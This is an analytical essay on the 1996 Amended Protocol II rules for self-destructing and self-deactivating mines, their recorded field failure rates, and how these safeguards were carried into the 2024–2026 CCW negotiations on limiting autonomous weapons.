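# The 1996 mine self-destruct rules as a model for limits on autonomous weapons

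## What the 1996 mine rules require

Since December 1998 an international treaty has allowed its parties to scatter anti-personnel mines from a distance only if the mines destroy or disable themselves on a fixed schedule. Diplomats now propose time limits, area limits and fail-safe mechanisms for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those tasks. The question is which parts of the mine model carry over to such weapons.

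The 1996 mine rules are in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states concluded in Geneva in 1980. Each protocol to the convention restricts one class of weapon, and meetings of the parties decide by consensus. According to the foreword of *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), a booklet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the convention builds on two older rules: armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they must not use weapons that inflict excessive suffering. Protocol II applies these rules to mines and booby-traps, and a review conference adopted the stricter amended version on 3 May 1996. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), explains that the separate Ottawa ban of 1997 came about because the parties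 could not agree to prohibit anti-personnel mines altogether. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 107 parties to the amended protocol, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan (Verdragenbank, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*).

The protocol addresses weapons that stay dangerous after their military use has ended. An army may want to block a valley for a few days, but an ordinary anti-personnel mine typically stays active for thirty years, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Amended Mines Protocol* (1999), on which the US Senate based its vote to ratify. When President Clinton sent the text to the Senate, he wrote in the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997) that these mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people every year.

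### The older rules of 1907 and 1980

Governments had tried to make naval weapons disarm themselves long before 1996. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 (reproduced in full by the US State Department's Office of the Historian) forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target. The 1996 rules count their time limits from when the mine is in place rather than from when human control ends.

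The Hague text had weaknesses that reappeared in the 1996 rules. States without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also applied only if every belligerent in a war was a party. It has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, according to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, although it influenced customary law on sea mines.

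The first Protocol II, which the ICRC publishes as *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980), let an army scatter mines on land in an area with military objectives if it could accurately record their location or if each mine had an effective neutralizing mechanism. An army that could record locations accurately could therefore scatter mines that lasted for decades. A neutralizing mechanism had to work once the mine no longer served its military purpose, but the protocol set no time limit in days and no maximum failure rate. It also had no rule on detectability. It allowed the mechanism to be a remote-controlled off-switch, which the 1996 standards for anti-personnel mines do not.

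### The 30-day and 120-day standards

Amended Protocol II, published in the conference papers as *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), replaced that choice with numerical requirements that depend on a few definitions. A remotely delivered mine is one that an army drops from an aircraft or fires into an area, for example with artillery or rockets, instead of placing it directly. Mines from a land-based launcher less than 500 metres away do not count, provided the army follows the rules for hand-laid mines. An anti-personnel mine is one "primarily designed" to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person.

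The protocol distinguishes several ways for a mine to end its own life:

- Self-destruction: an automatic mechanism, built in or attached, destroys the munition.
- Self-neutralization: a built-in automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it.
- Self-deactivation: the munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

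Every remotely delivered anti-personnel mine must have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. With both features combined, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. Compared with a mine that stays active for thirty years, 120 days is a reduction of about 99%.

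These percentages apply to how the mine is "designed and constructed." The Technical Annex, which sets them, does not prescribe a test procedure, a sample size, or conditions of temperature or terrain. Croatia's delegate regretted that negotiators had lowered the requirement to 90%, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), which covers the session that adopted the protocol. Brazil's delegate said that work remained to be done on national quality control of the mechanisms.

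Take 10,000 activated mines that only just meet the standard. At day 30, up to 1,000 of them remain. At day 120, at most 10 may still function. If none of the stragglers blows up late, the back-up must have disabled 990 of the 1,000, so self-deactivation may fail in at most 1% of the mines that did not self-destruct:

10% × 1% = 0.1%, or 10 mines in 10,000

The 120-day limit restricts only the product of the timer's and the back-up's failure rates. If a manufacturer's timers fail in 1% of 10,000 mines, 100 mines are left over, and the back-up can fail in 10% of those and still meet the limit. Mines that meet the limit can still leave explosives on the ground. If the timers fail in 1,000 of the 10,000 mines and the back-up disables 990 of those, the 990 still contain explosive, and a person who finds one can't easily tell it from the 10 that work.

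### When one cause defeats both mechanisms

Multiplying the two rates is safe only if the 1% is the back-up's failure rate among mines whose self-destruct mechanism has already failed. Suppose a manufacturer tests the back-up on sound mines and finds that it fails 1% of the time. That figure applies to mines with failed timers only if they are no more likely than others to have a failed back-up. A bad production batch, a hard landing or water in the casing could damage both mechanisms in the same mine. Engineers treat such shared failures as a separate problem, because adding a second safeguard helps much less when a single event can disable both.

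If such a shared cause raises the back-up's failure rate among the 1,000 leftover mines from 1% to 20%, 200 mines stay live, which is twenty times the limit, even though the timers fail no more often than before. Even a back-up that fails in only 1% of the whole batch, or 100 mines, could break the standard. If the timers also failed in all 100 of those mines, the number left live would be ten times the limit.

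Colin King of the consultancy Fenix Insight told a 2015 meeting in Geneva that these mechanisms can malfunction in combat conditions that no test can simulate, according to the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2015). King was talking about anti-vehicle mines, but the mechanisms are of the same kind. He also rated self-deactivation the most reliable safeguard.

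To self-destruct, a mine needs a timer to run to the end and then set off the charge, so a break anywhere in that sequence leaves the mine whole and possibly live. Self-deactivation only requires the battery to run down, since the fuze cannot fire without electricity. Most damage to a battery only makes this happen sooner. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations made this argument about cheap mines from countries with little technology, saying that poor production quality would simply make them stop working sooner than expected. A timer and a fuze can even share one battery without much danger, because a battery that dies early prevents self-destruction but also disarms the mine.

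A timer backed by a battery that runs down is more credible than two timers, because two timers of the same make could both jam and leave a live mine. The fuze must depend on the battery, since a mine that a footstep sets off mechanically would stay live after the battery died. The protocol also forbids fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device, which fires when someone tampers with the mine, if the device can still work after the mine has deactivated. Some conditions might still interfere with both mechanisms. Severe cold, for example, could stall the timer and slow the battery's discharge.

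### The softer rule for anti-vehicle mines

None of these numbers applies to anti-vehicle mines. Article 6(3) of Amended Protocol II requires remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes them and a backup self-deactivation feature, but only "to the extent feasible." The mine should stop functioning when it no longer serves its military purpose. This repeats the 1980 formula and sets no deadline or maximum failure rate. For anti-vehicle mines that soldiers lay by hand, the protocol sets no limit on lifespan and does not require a fenced perimeter.

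On the day of adoption, China's delegate, Sha Zukang, stated that in China's view the article did not prohibit remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines that lacked an effective mechanism, according to the United Nations record. At the same meeting, twenty states, including the United States, recorded their view that an anti-handling device does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine. An anti-vehicle mine that can kill a person who tries to lift it therefore stays under the looser rule.

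The detectability rule covers all anti-personnel mines, however an army lays them, and no anti-vehicle mines. Each anti-personnel mine must produce a signal on commonly available detectors equal to that of at least 8 grammes of iron in a single mass. Mines made before 1997 may meet the rule with a piece of metal attached before laying, as long as it does not come off easily. According to the Senate committee, the US Department of Defense had determined that the signal from 8 grammes of iron stands out against the background noise of a common metal detector.

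The detectability rule matters for mines still in the ground after their timers and batteries run out. It does nothing for a person who steps on a mine before it is found, and Mexico's delegate objected in 1996 that it would not spare "a single victim" while the mine stayed in place. But mines that are hard to detect take longer and cost more to clear. At the 2015 meeting, Calvin Ruysen of the demining charity HALO Trust described Somaliland, where anti-vehicle mines with very little metal lay along the roads. He estimated that if the mines had had metal cases, the territory could have been free of mines by 2012 and donors would have saved about $30 million. States spent five years on a draft protocol to close the gap for anti-vehicle mines, but it failed in 2006 over detectability and active life, according to the GICHD report.

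### Duties that stay with people

Besides the mechanisms, Amended Protocol II makes each party to a conflict responsible for all the mines it uses and imposes duties on it before, during and after the fighting.

A party must record the mines it lays. For a hand-laid minefield, the record should show the exact position of every mine where feasible. For scattered mines, the record contains the estimated location and area, the number and type of mines, the date and time of laying, and the self-destruction periods. The location is only estimated because nobody can know the exact position of every mine that falls from an aircraft. India's delegate argued at the adoption session that remotely delivered mines could not be accurately located or mapped, with or without self-destruction, so India wanted a complete ban on them.

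The army must also give effective advance warning of any delivery that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". It must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, weighing the minefield's short-term and long-term effects.

An army may use hand-laid anti-personnel mines that lack the required mechanisms only inside a marked perimeter that military personnel monitor and that has fencing or other protection to keep civilians out. It must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over the job. These duties lapse only if enemy action forces the army to give up control of the area, and they resume if it regains control. The army may use Claymore-type directional fragmentation mines without the marked perimeter for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by and monitors the area.

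An army laying anti-personnel mines by hand can either build the limit into the mine or post people around it. An army scattering them must build the limit in, since it may have nobody on the ground to put up a fence. King objected in 2015 that human safeguards rely on the discipline of the party using the mines, and that barriers disappear before the mines do. He preferred to combine human safeguards with built-in limits.

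When active hostilities end, whoever controls the ground must clear, remove, destroy or safely maintain the mines without delay. A party that has lost the ground must hand over its records, with some security exceptions while troops are still in enemy territory, and must help with clearance as far as the new holder allows. These duties apply even to self-destructing mines, so in the example of 10,000 mines they cover the 1,000 left on day 30.

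### Deferral and the lack of checks

When joining, a state with old stockpiles could declare that it would defer the detectability rule for mines from before 1997, and the self-destruction and self-deactivation rules for mines produced before the protocol entered into force. The deferral could last up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force, until 3 December 2007. In the meantime, the state had to minimize its use of non-compliant mines as far as feasible, and its remotely delivered anti-personnel mines needed at least one of the two mechanisms. It could not export non-compliant mines.

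China, Pakistan and Russia deferred both the detectability rules and the rules on self-destruction and self-deactivation. Latvia deferred only the first set, and Ukraine only the second. Belarus deferred the second set for hand-laid mines only. Hungary formally declined to use the deferral.

Article 14 obliges each party to prevent and punish violations by people under its own jurisdiction, and to consult the other parties about problems. The parties meet annually and exchange reports, which may cover "any of" a list of topics, including technical compliance. There are no inspectors and no procedure for establishing a breach. The European Union had wanted a binding verification mechanism, and Clinton told the Senate that the provisions were less rigorous than the United States had proposed. Belgium's delegate warned in 1996 that without verification and punishment, states could avoid the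 new obligations whenever they wished. Other states liked the arrangement, and Pakistan later praised its "non-intrusive" character.

Compliance is also hard to verify for practical reasons that more political will would not remove. A minority of the Senate committee judged it "virtually impossible" to verify whether deployed mines met the self-destruction and self-deactivation requirements, because aircraft disperse them in large numbers over wide areas.

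At the annual conference in November 2007, a month before the deferral period ended, the European Union encouraged the deferring states to report on their compliance, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010). China replied that its forces had begun to modify stockpiled mines and would meet the deadline. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Goose (2007), in *Statement on the Mine Ban Treaty, CCW Ninth Annual Conference*, said that only Pakistan had given a clear assurance, in one sentence without details. He had heard nothing about compliance from Russia, Belarus or Ukraine. A year later his colleague Hiznay (2008), in *Statement on General Observations, 10th Annual Conference of States Parties*, complained that the deadline had passed with little transparency about whether and how states had met it, and "with no inquiries from other States Parties".

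## How self-destructing munitions performed and how states responded

Nobody inspects mines for compliance with the 1996 rules, so the best evidence on how self-destruct mechanisms perform in war comes from the crews who clear the ground afterwards. Clearance crews collected usable data on US mines in Kuwait in 1991 and on an Israeli artillery bomblet in Lebanon in 2006. The 1996 limits covered neither weapon, because the Gulf War came before them and the bomblet is not a mine. But both cases show how much worse these mechanisms can perform in the field than in tests.

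### US mines in Kuwait, 1991

US forces used 117,634 mines in the Gulf War, all designed to self-destruct, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a study by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's investigative agency. Aircraft dropped nearly all of them in Gator cluster bombs, which mix anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines. Marine artillery fired the other 864. The timers ran for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if a timer failed, the mine's battery was supposed to run down within 120 days.

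The Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked in 99.99% of mines and self-deactivation in more than 99.999%. It based this on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines, which left no live mine behind. The true rate of live mines under the same conditions is therefore very probably below 1 in 22,000, but it could be higher in the field.

After the war Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber airbase. CMS reported finding 1,977 dud US mines there. At the Pentagon's failure rate, all the mines used in the war should have left about 12 duds.

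| Type of mine | Used in the war | Duds found in one sector | Duds as a share of mines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAM (artillery, anti-vehicle) | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| ADAM (artillery, anti-personnel) | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| Gator, anti-vehicle | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| All | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The first row cannot be right, and the Department of Defense emphasized this in its reply to the draft report. It said that CMS had misidentified ordnance, that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded munitions, and that no evidence linked US mines to any American casualty. GAO answered that the Pentagon had offered no alternative figures. The Pentagon's own programme manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged its records thorough and accurate. However, GAO had not examined the evidence behind the company's counts.

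The Pentagon's objection doesn't reconcile the dud count with its claimed 99.99% reliability. Excluding all the artillery mines still leaves 1,046 Gator duds, and CMS would have had to misidentify about 99% of those as well for the claim to hold. Nor would the claim hold if US forces had used many thousands more mines than they reported, as some military experts suggested they might have. The forces had only about 2 million self-destructing mines in the region, and at the claimed rate even all of those would have left about 200 duds.

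The true failure rate is still unknown, because the count of duds covers one sector while the count of mines used covers the whole war, including Iraq. According to a 1998 army field manual, 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct, and an army study in 2000 put the dud rate of RAAM mines at over 7% with short timers and over 10% with long ones. Most of these figures would satisfy the treaty's limit of 10% at 30 days. The negotiators' lowered requirement of 90% was closer to field performance than the Pentagon's figure.

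The timers also did little to protect soldiers who had to cross the ground while the mines were active. According to an army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and American units manoeuvred through minefields they had not known about. Some commanders became reluctant to use mines where their own troops might have to pass.

### The M85 in Lebanon, 2006

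The M85 is an Israeli bomblet. An artillery shell releases 49 of them over its target. Each should explode on impact. If one does not, a slow-burning pyrotechnic delay should set it off a few seconds later. Manufacturers and several governments put the M85's failure rate below 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) tested those figures against evidence from strike sites in southern Lebanon. Norwegian People's Aid, a demining charity, published the study during negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty, and the study argued against exempting bomblets that self-destruct. Israel had not released data on its strikes, so the researchers estimated how many bomblets had landed at each site by counting empty shells and their detachable base units and multiplying by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. They then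 compared the total with the number of duds that clearance teams and landowners had found.

The researchers confirmed 19 M85 sites and studied six in detail. Three of the six had enough evidence to establish firm minimum dud rates, which were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. Together, these three sites had 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets, or about 11%. These rates exclude shells that opened too low or not at all. Including them would have raised the rate at the third site to 25%.

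The gap comes partly from how armies test. Norway fired 9,408 M85s onto hard gravel in 2006 and got 104 duds, or 1.1%. The impact fuze almost always works on such ground, so only 35 bomblets needed their self-destruct mechanism, which worked in 26 and failed in 9. Without the mechanism, the failure rate would have been 1.4%, so the advertised figure of about 1% mostly reflected the reliability of the impact fuze.

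Nine failures out of 35 is 26%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 42%. The failure rate matters more for a mine than for a bomblet, because every mine that nobody triggers depends on its self-destruct mechanism. A mine with the M85's mechanism would exceed the treaty's 10% limit. But US scatterable mines use electronic timers rather than a burning delay, so the figure doesn't apply directly to them.

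The M85 is also a real case of one cause disabling two mechanisms. Neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct delay can work until the bomblet has armed itself, and both act on the same detonator. About half the duds from normally opened shells in Lebanon were fully armed, so both mechanisms had failed. The M85 has no battery that runs down, so it lacks the back-up that the 1996 rules require of scattered anti-personnel mines. The Lebanon figures are therefore evidence about self-destruction without that back-up.

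King and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased, since they could only study strikes that someone had reported because of duds. At another site the demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG) estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3%, although it expected a fuller search to find more duds. Other conditions favoured the bomblet, as the ground was mostly hard, the ammunition was well kept, and the gun crews were not under fire. The M85 also failed much less often than older US bomblets without self-destruction, but the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from the mechanism rather than better manufacture.

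Norwegian People's Aid has since reissued the study. The charity's *Notice of Re-Release* rejected the idea that any submunition could reach a 1% failure rate in combat.

### Duds that a victim can still set off

A dud is a munition that did not explode as intended, whether or not a person can still set it off. Only 9 of the 104 duds in the Norwegian tests were armed, so counting armed duds alone lowers the failure rate from 1.1% to 0.1%. In 2007, Germany proposed that the CCW restrict only cluster munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more. King and colleagues calculated that this could allow weapons with a total failure rate of 10%.

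Unarmed duds were less safe than their designers expected. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment put 93 unarmed M85s in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 exploded, though the scientists had predicted that none would. A cement mixer is harsher than most handling a bomblet gets in a field, but one light hammer blow could also arm an M85. In April 2007, a buried M85 killed a woman who disturbed it while working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata.

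The distinction between a dud and a working mine matters more for scatterable mines, because a dead battery should stop the fuze from firing. In one US test of the Volcano mine system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but GAO lists only one as a dud that could still explode and 24 as duds that had never armed. CMS did not establish how many of the 1,977 duds it counted could still have worked as mines, so its count contradicts the Pentagon's claim about self-destruction but doesn't test the claim about self-deactivation. Former CMS staff told GAO that what they took to be Gator duds had gone off without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war, possibly because of the desert heat. If they were right, the explosive was still dangerous, though a footstep might not have set it off.

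The Washington Times (2020) reported that Pentagon officials put the chance of a US anti-personnel mine being active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. That figure covers only working mines, not all the explosive objects that stay on the ground.

### A ban with no exception for timers

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It makes no exception for mines that self-destruct.

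One reason is that a timer doesn't make a mine any safer while it is active. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* points out that an anti-personnel mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, whether it lasts for a month or a few days. The other reason is that timers fail, and the M85's record suggests that governments may not learn how often until after a war. Compliance with a total ban also doesn't depend on a failure rate. Any anti-personnel mine in an army's depot is evidence of a breach, apart from the few that the convention lets states keep for training. A percentage limit depends on tests that may not predict performance in combat.

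The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and has argued that long-lasting mines cause most of the harm. In a 2020 memo, the Department of Defense distinguished "persistent" mines, which can stay dangerous indefinitely, from those that destroy and deactivate themselves. In published answers to questions that year, the department said its policy protected civilians more than Amended Protocol II requires, partly because all US mines, including anti-vehicle mines, had these safety features.

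The military case for mines is that they slow attacking infantry and steer it into places where the defender can fire on it. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025), by a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, calls them potentially invaluable in this role. It also reports that a 1996 ICRC study, updated in 2004, found no evidence of high military value. Evidence from the Gulf War is inconclusive. No US service could show that the 117,634 US mines had caused any enemy loss, but the records were poor and nobody knows how often Iraqi troops encountered them.

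The American argument is strong for the years after a war, because even a timer that fails in 5% of mines removes most of the mines that would otherwise lie in the ground for decades. But it is weak for the days when the mines are active, and it depends on other states trusting figures that they cannot check.

### The failed talks on anti-vehicle mines

The Ottawa Convention does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and the soft rule of 1996 still applies to them because the CCW talks of 2001 to 2006 failed to agree on requirements for detectability and active life. Both requirements would have made the mines less useful to armies, since a mine with little metal is hard for the enemy to find, and a minefield meant to guard a border for years is of little use if it expires in weeks. China had already interpreted the 1996 rule loosely, and because the talks required consensus, states with such objections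 could block an agreement without a majority.

The technology was available, at least to a rich army. Three-quarters of the self-destructing mines the United States used in 1991 were anti-vehicle mines.

### The withdrawals since 2025

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence cited the growing military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice. According to MAG, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be bound on 27 December 2025, and the dates for Finland and Poland were 10 January and 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026) noted in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before.

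All five states remain parties to Amended Protocol II, a separate treaty, despite withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention. They have moved from a total ban to the 1996 rules, which include the 30-day and 120-day standards for scattered anti-personnel mines and the perimeter rules for hand-laid ones.

The Baltic states plan a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep and would lay anti-personnel mines there only once fighting had begun, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026). The mines may have self-destruct mechanisms, but Delval and Rogers point out that these can fail and never completely remove the risk to civilians.

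Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines of all ages killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. It lists new use and production among the causes.

### Ukraine and current US policy

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the Ottawa Convention does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed since it joined. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to sustain, because the purpose of the convention is to restrain the use of mines in war. Abramson reports that the other members rejected the suspension.

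By then the United States had decided to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said in November 2024 that they were designed to self-destruct, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. The Lieber Institute gives their maximum lifespan as two weeks, well under the 30-day limit, but considers Ukraine's use of them a probable breach of the Ottawa Convention. Russia, which never joined that convention, has scattered mines with self-destruct timers, including the rocket-fired POM-3, in Ukraine since 2022.

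Both countries are parties to Amended Protocol II, but it does not require them to publish failure rates. The Stimson Center warns that the United States last produced such mines in 1997 and that their failure rates are now often unknown. Old mines could still comply with the treaty even if they now fail more often than it allows, because its percentages apply only to how mines are designed and built.

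US policy has changed repeatedly. In 2020 the first Trump administration allowed self-destructing mines anywhere in the world, with a maximum life of 30 days. In 2022 the Biden administration limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula and banned their export, but it made an exception for Ukraine two years later. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the 2022 policy and asked for a new policy within 90 days that would lift the geographic limits, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

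Until a new policy replaces it, Hegseth's memo lets the Pentagon use remotely delivered anti-personnel mines only if they are detectable and have self-destruction and self-deactivation features that comply with the 1996 treaty. The treaty has thus become the working standard of US policy for scattered mines. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the army was testing an autonomous version of its Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres.

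## How the mine safeguards entered the talks on autonomous weapons

Draft rules for autonomous weapons use terms from the 1996 mine rules. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has discussed these weapons since 2017, worked from 2024 to 2026 on an evolving draft known as the rolling text. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group. One clause of the draft lists self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralization, the three mechanisms defined in Amended Protocol II, but the draft includes none of the protocol's numerical requirements for them.

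### From mines to autonomous weapons

In 2023, the parties to the CCW told the group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "taking into account the example of existing Protocols within the Convention", according to the mandate quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The mine protocol is the only one with deadlines for a weapon to stop working, though the mandate does not single it out.

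The United States had made the connection earlier, in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons. The paper cited self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralization mechanisms as examples of automatic functions that reduce the danger to civilians, an argument close to the American case for self-destructing mines. In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons that included such mechanisms. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a later version, whose sponsors included Australia, Canada, Estonia and Japan. According to its title, the prohibitions and other measures rest on existing international humanitarian law, whereas the 30-day and 120-day limits for mines were new obligations.

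Limits on time and area have a history partly separate from the mine safeguards. In 2021 the ICRC recommended limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, so that a commander could still judge a specific attack. The GGE's 2023 report also included limits on target types, duration and geographical scope, according to Digital Watch. A mine's timer has the narrower purpose of stopping the weapon from outlasting its military use.

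The January 2023 version of the US Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons that complete their engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or ask the operator for further input. The directive gives no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. A commander can therefore set a longer limit for a longer mission, but may not extend the 30-day limit for a scattered anti-personnel mine.

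### What the December 2025 draft required

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) does not cite Amended Protocol II. It mentions the CCW's protocols only in a general clause about cases they do not cover.

The draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and paragraph 7 of section III lists measures by which states "should" ensure it. After a first item on the chain of command, the list continues:

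- B: Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- C: The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- D: People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism.
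- E: The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Clause D is the closest to the mine rules, but because it says "and/or", an off-switch alone would satisfy it. The first mine protocol of 1980 also accepted a remote-controlled switch, but the 1996 standards for scattered anti-personnel mines removed that option. Under the draft, a state that chose an automatic mechanism would not need a back-up.

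The word "perimeter" in clause E also means something different from what it means in the mine protocol. The perimeter around hand-laid mines is there to keep civilians out, while the one in the 2025 draft confines the weapon to an area. The clause does not require anyone to mark the area or warn the people living there.

Clause C has no counterpart in the mine rules, because a mine cannot revise its own instructions.

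| | Scattered anti-personnel mines, 1996 | Autonomous weapons, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Active life | 30 days, with a back-up by day 120 | A limit on duration, without a figure |
| Permitted failures | 10% at 30 days, 0.1% at 120 days | No figure |
| Mechanisms | Self-destruction and self-deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or one automatic mechanism |
| Legal wording | Binding | "Should" |
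| Testing | No test procedure | Testing that includes realistic simulations |
| After the fighting | Duty to clear and to hand over records | No specific duty |

Under clause B, a state could limit a weapon's mission to ten minutes or to six months, as long as those responsible could still anticipate and control the effects. The clause is flexible because the same period could be harmless for a weapon that guards a ship at sea and dangerous for one that searches a town, whereas a mine stays where it lands, so one figure can cover every mine of a class. This doesn't explain why the draft has no maximum failure rate for the mechanism itself, since such a rate could apply to whatever time limit the commander chose.

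The draft is stronger than the mine rules on testing, since those rules prescribe no test. It says that states should test autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations of how they would use them. Experience in Kuwait and Lebanon, where proving-ground tests turned out to have given far too favourable a picture, suggests that such testing is worth requiring. But unlike the mine rules, the draft sets no score that a weapon must reach.

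### The argument over "should"

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A machine-generated transcript shows that states spent much of that week arguing about whether the measures were obligations or suggestions (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)).

The ICRC's delegate argued that the measures were already a bare minimum. They set no maximum area or time, and the clauses on scale and deactivation used the word "can", so a user had to be able to limit or deactivate the weapon but did not necessarily have to do so. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary, even if the details varied from case to case. Bangladesh warned that the wording could turn "essential safeguards into options". Pakistan preferred mandatory language and did not want states to be able to choose which measures on the list to apply.

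Canada replied that the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together. Israel called them practical tools and wanted to add "where appropriate". It said that the United States and South Korea also did not see the list as requirements for every situation. Finland accepted the list as a set of examples. Norway's delegate described the chair's compromise wording as "quite clever" because it did not call the measures either mandatory or optional.

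Several states also worried that the text would require constant human supervision. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. This is a serious objection to requiring that a human be able to intervene throughout an operation, but a much weaker one to a preset time limit, since a timer is meant to stop a weapon that nobody is supervising. An air-defence system could be limited to a fixed area and period of operation without slowing its response to a missile.

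China proposed rewording the deactivation clause so that developers should incorporate appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". This resembles the "to the extent feasible" wording of the 1996 rule for anti-vehicle mines. China also wanted the clause on scale to keep the types of targets but drop duration and geographical scope. It argued that the legal test is whether an attack complies with IHL principles such as distinction, and that armies can meet this test in different ways on different battlefields.

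The chair had meanwhile deleted the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed this, but Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked him to restore the limit. Norway said that requiring a new authorization after a set number of attacks was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent. The mine rules never needed such a limit because a mine destroys itself when it explodes, whereas an autonomous gun or a reusable drone can attack many times before its time limit expires.

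In this debate, only Ukraine traced the measures to older weapons law. Its delegate said they had parallels going back to the Hague conventions and declarations of 1907, but did not name that year's convention on sea mines.

### What survived in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The list of measures was paragraph 36 in the July draft, paragraph 38 in the chair's suggestions early in the final week, paragraph 37 in his revised draft of 3 September and paragraph 36 again on the last day.

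The requirement of human control survived, but its wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Presenting the report to a preparatory meeting later in September, in den Bosch said that it required control and human judgement and specified measures for exercising them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Israel had supported the new wording because the older phrase could suggest continuous supervision. Norway was very sceptical of the change and said that the older phrase was "already a major concession".

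The evidence on the individual clauses is uneven:

- The clause on mission parameters was still in the text on the last day. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorized beforehand, according to the United Nations transcript.
- On 3 September the chair told delegates that the measures paragraph was in essence in line with the group's 2023 report, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. This suggests that the limits on target types, duration and area were still in the draft.
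- The restriction to military objectives by nature was gone before the final week. The ICRC had already protested against its removal from the July draft.
- The clause on deactivation and self-destruction was still under debate early in the final week, and the chair did not mention removing it when he explained his revised draft on 3 September.

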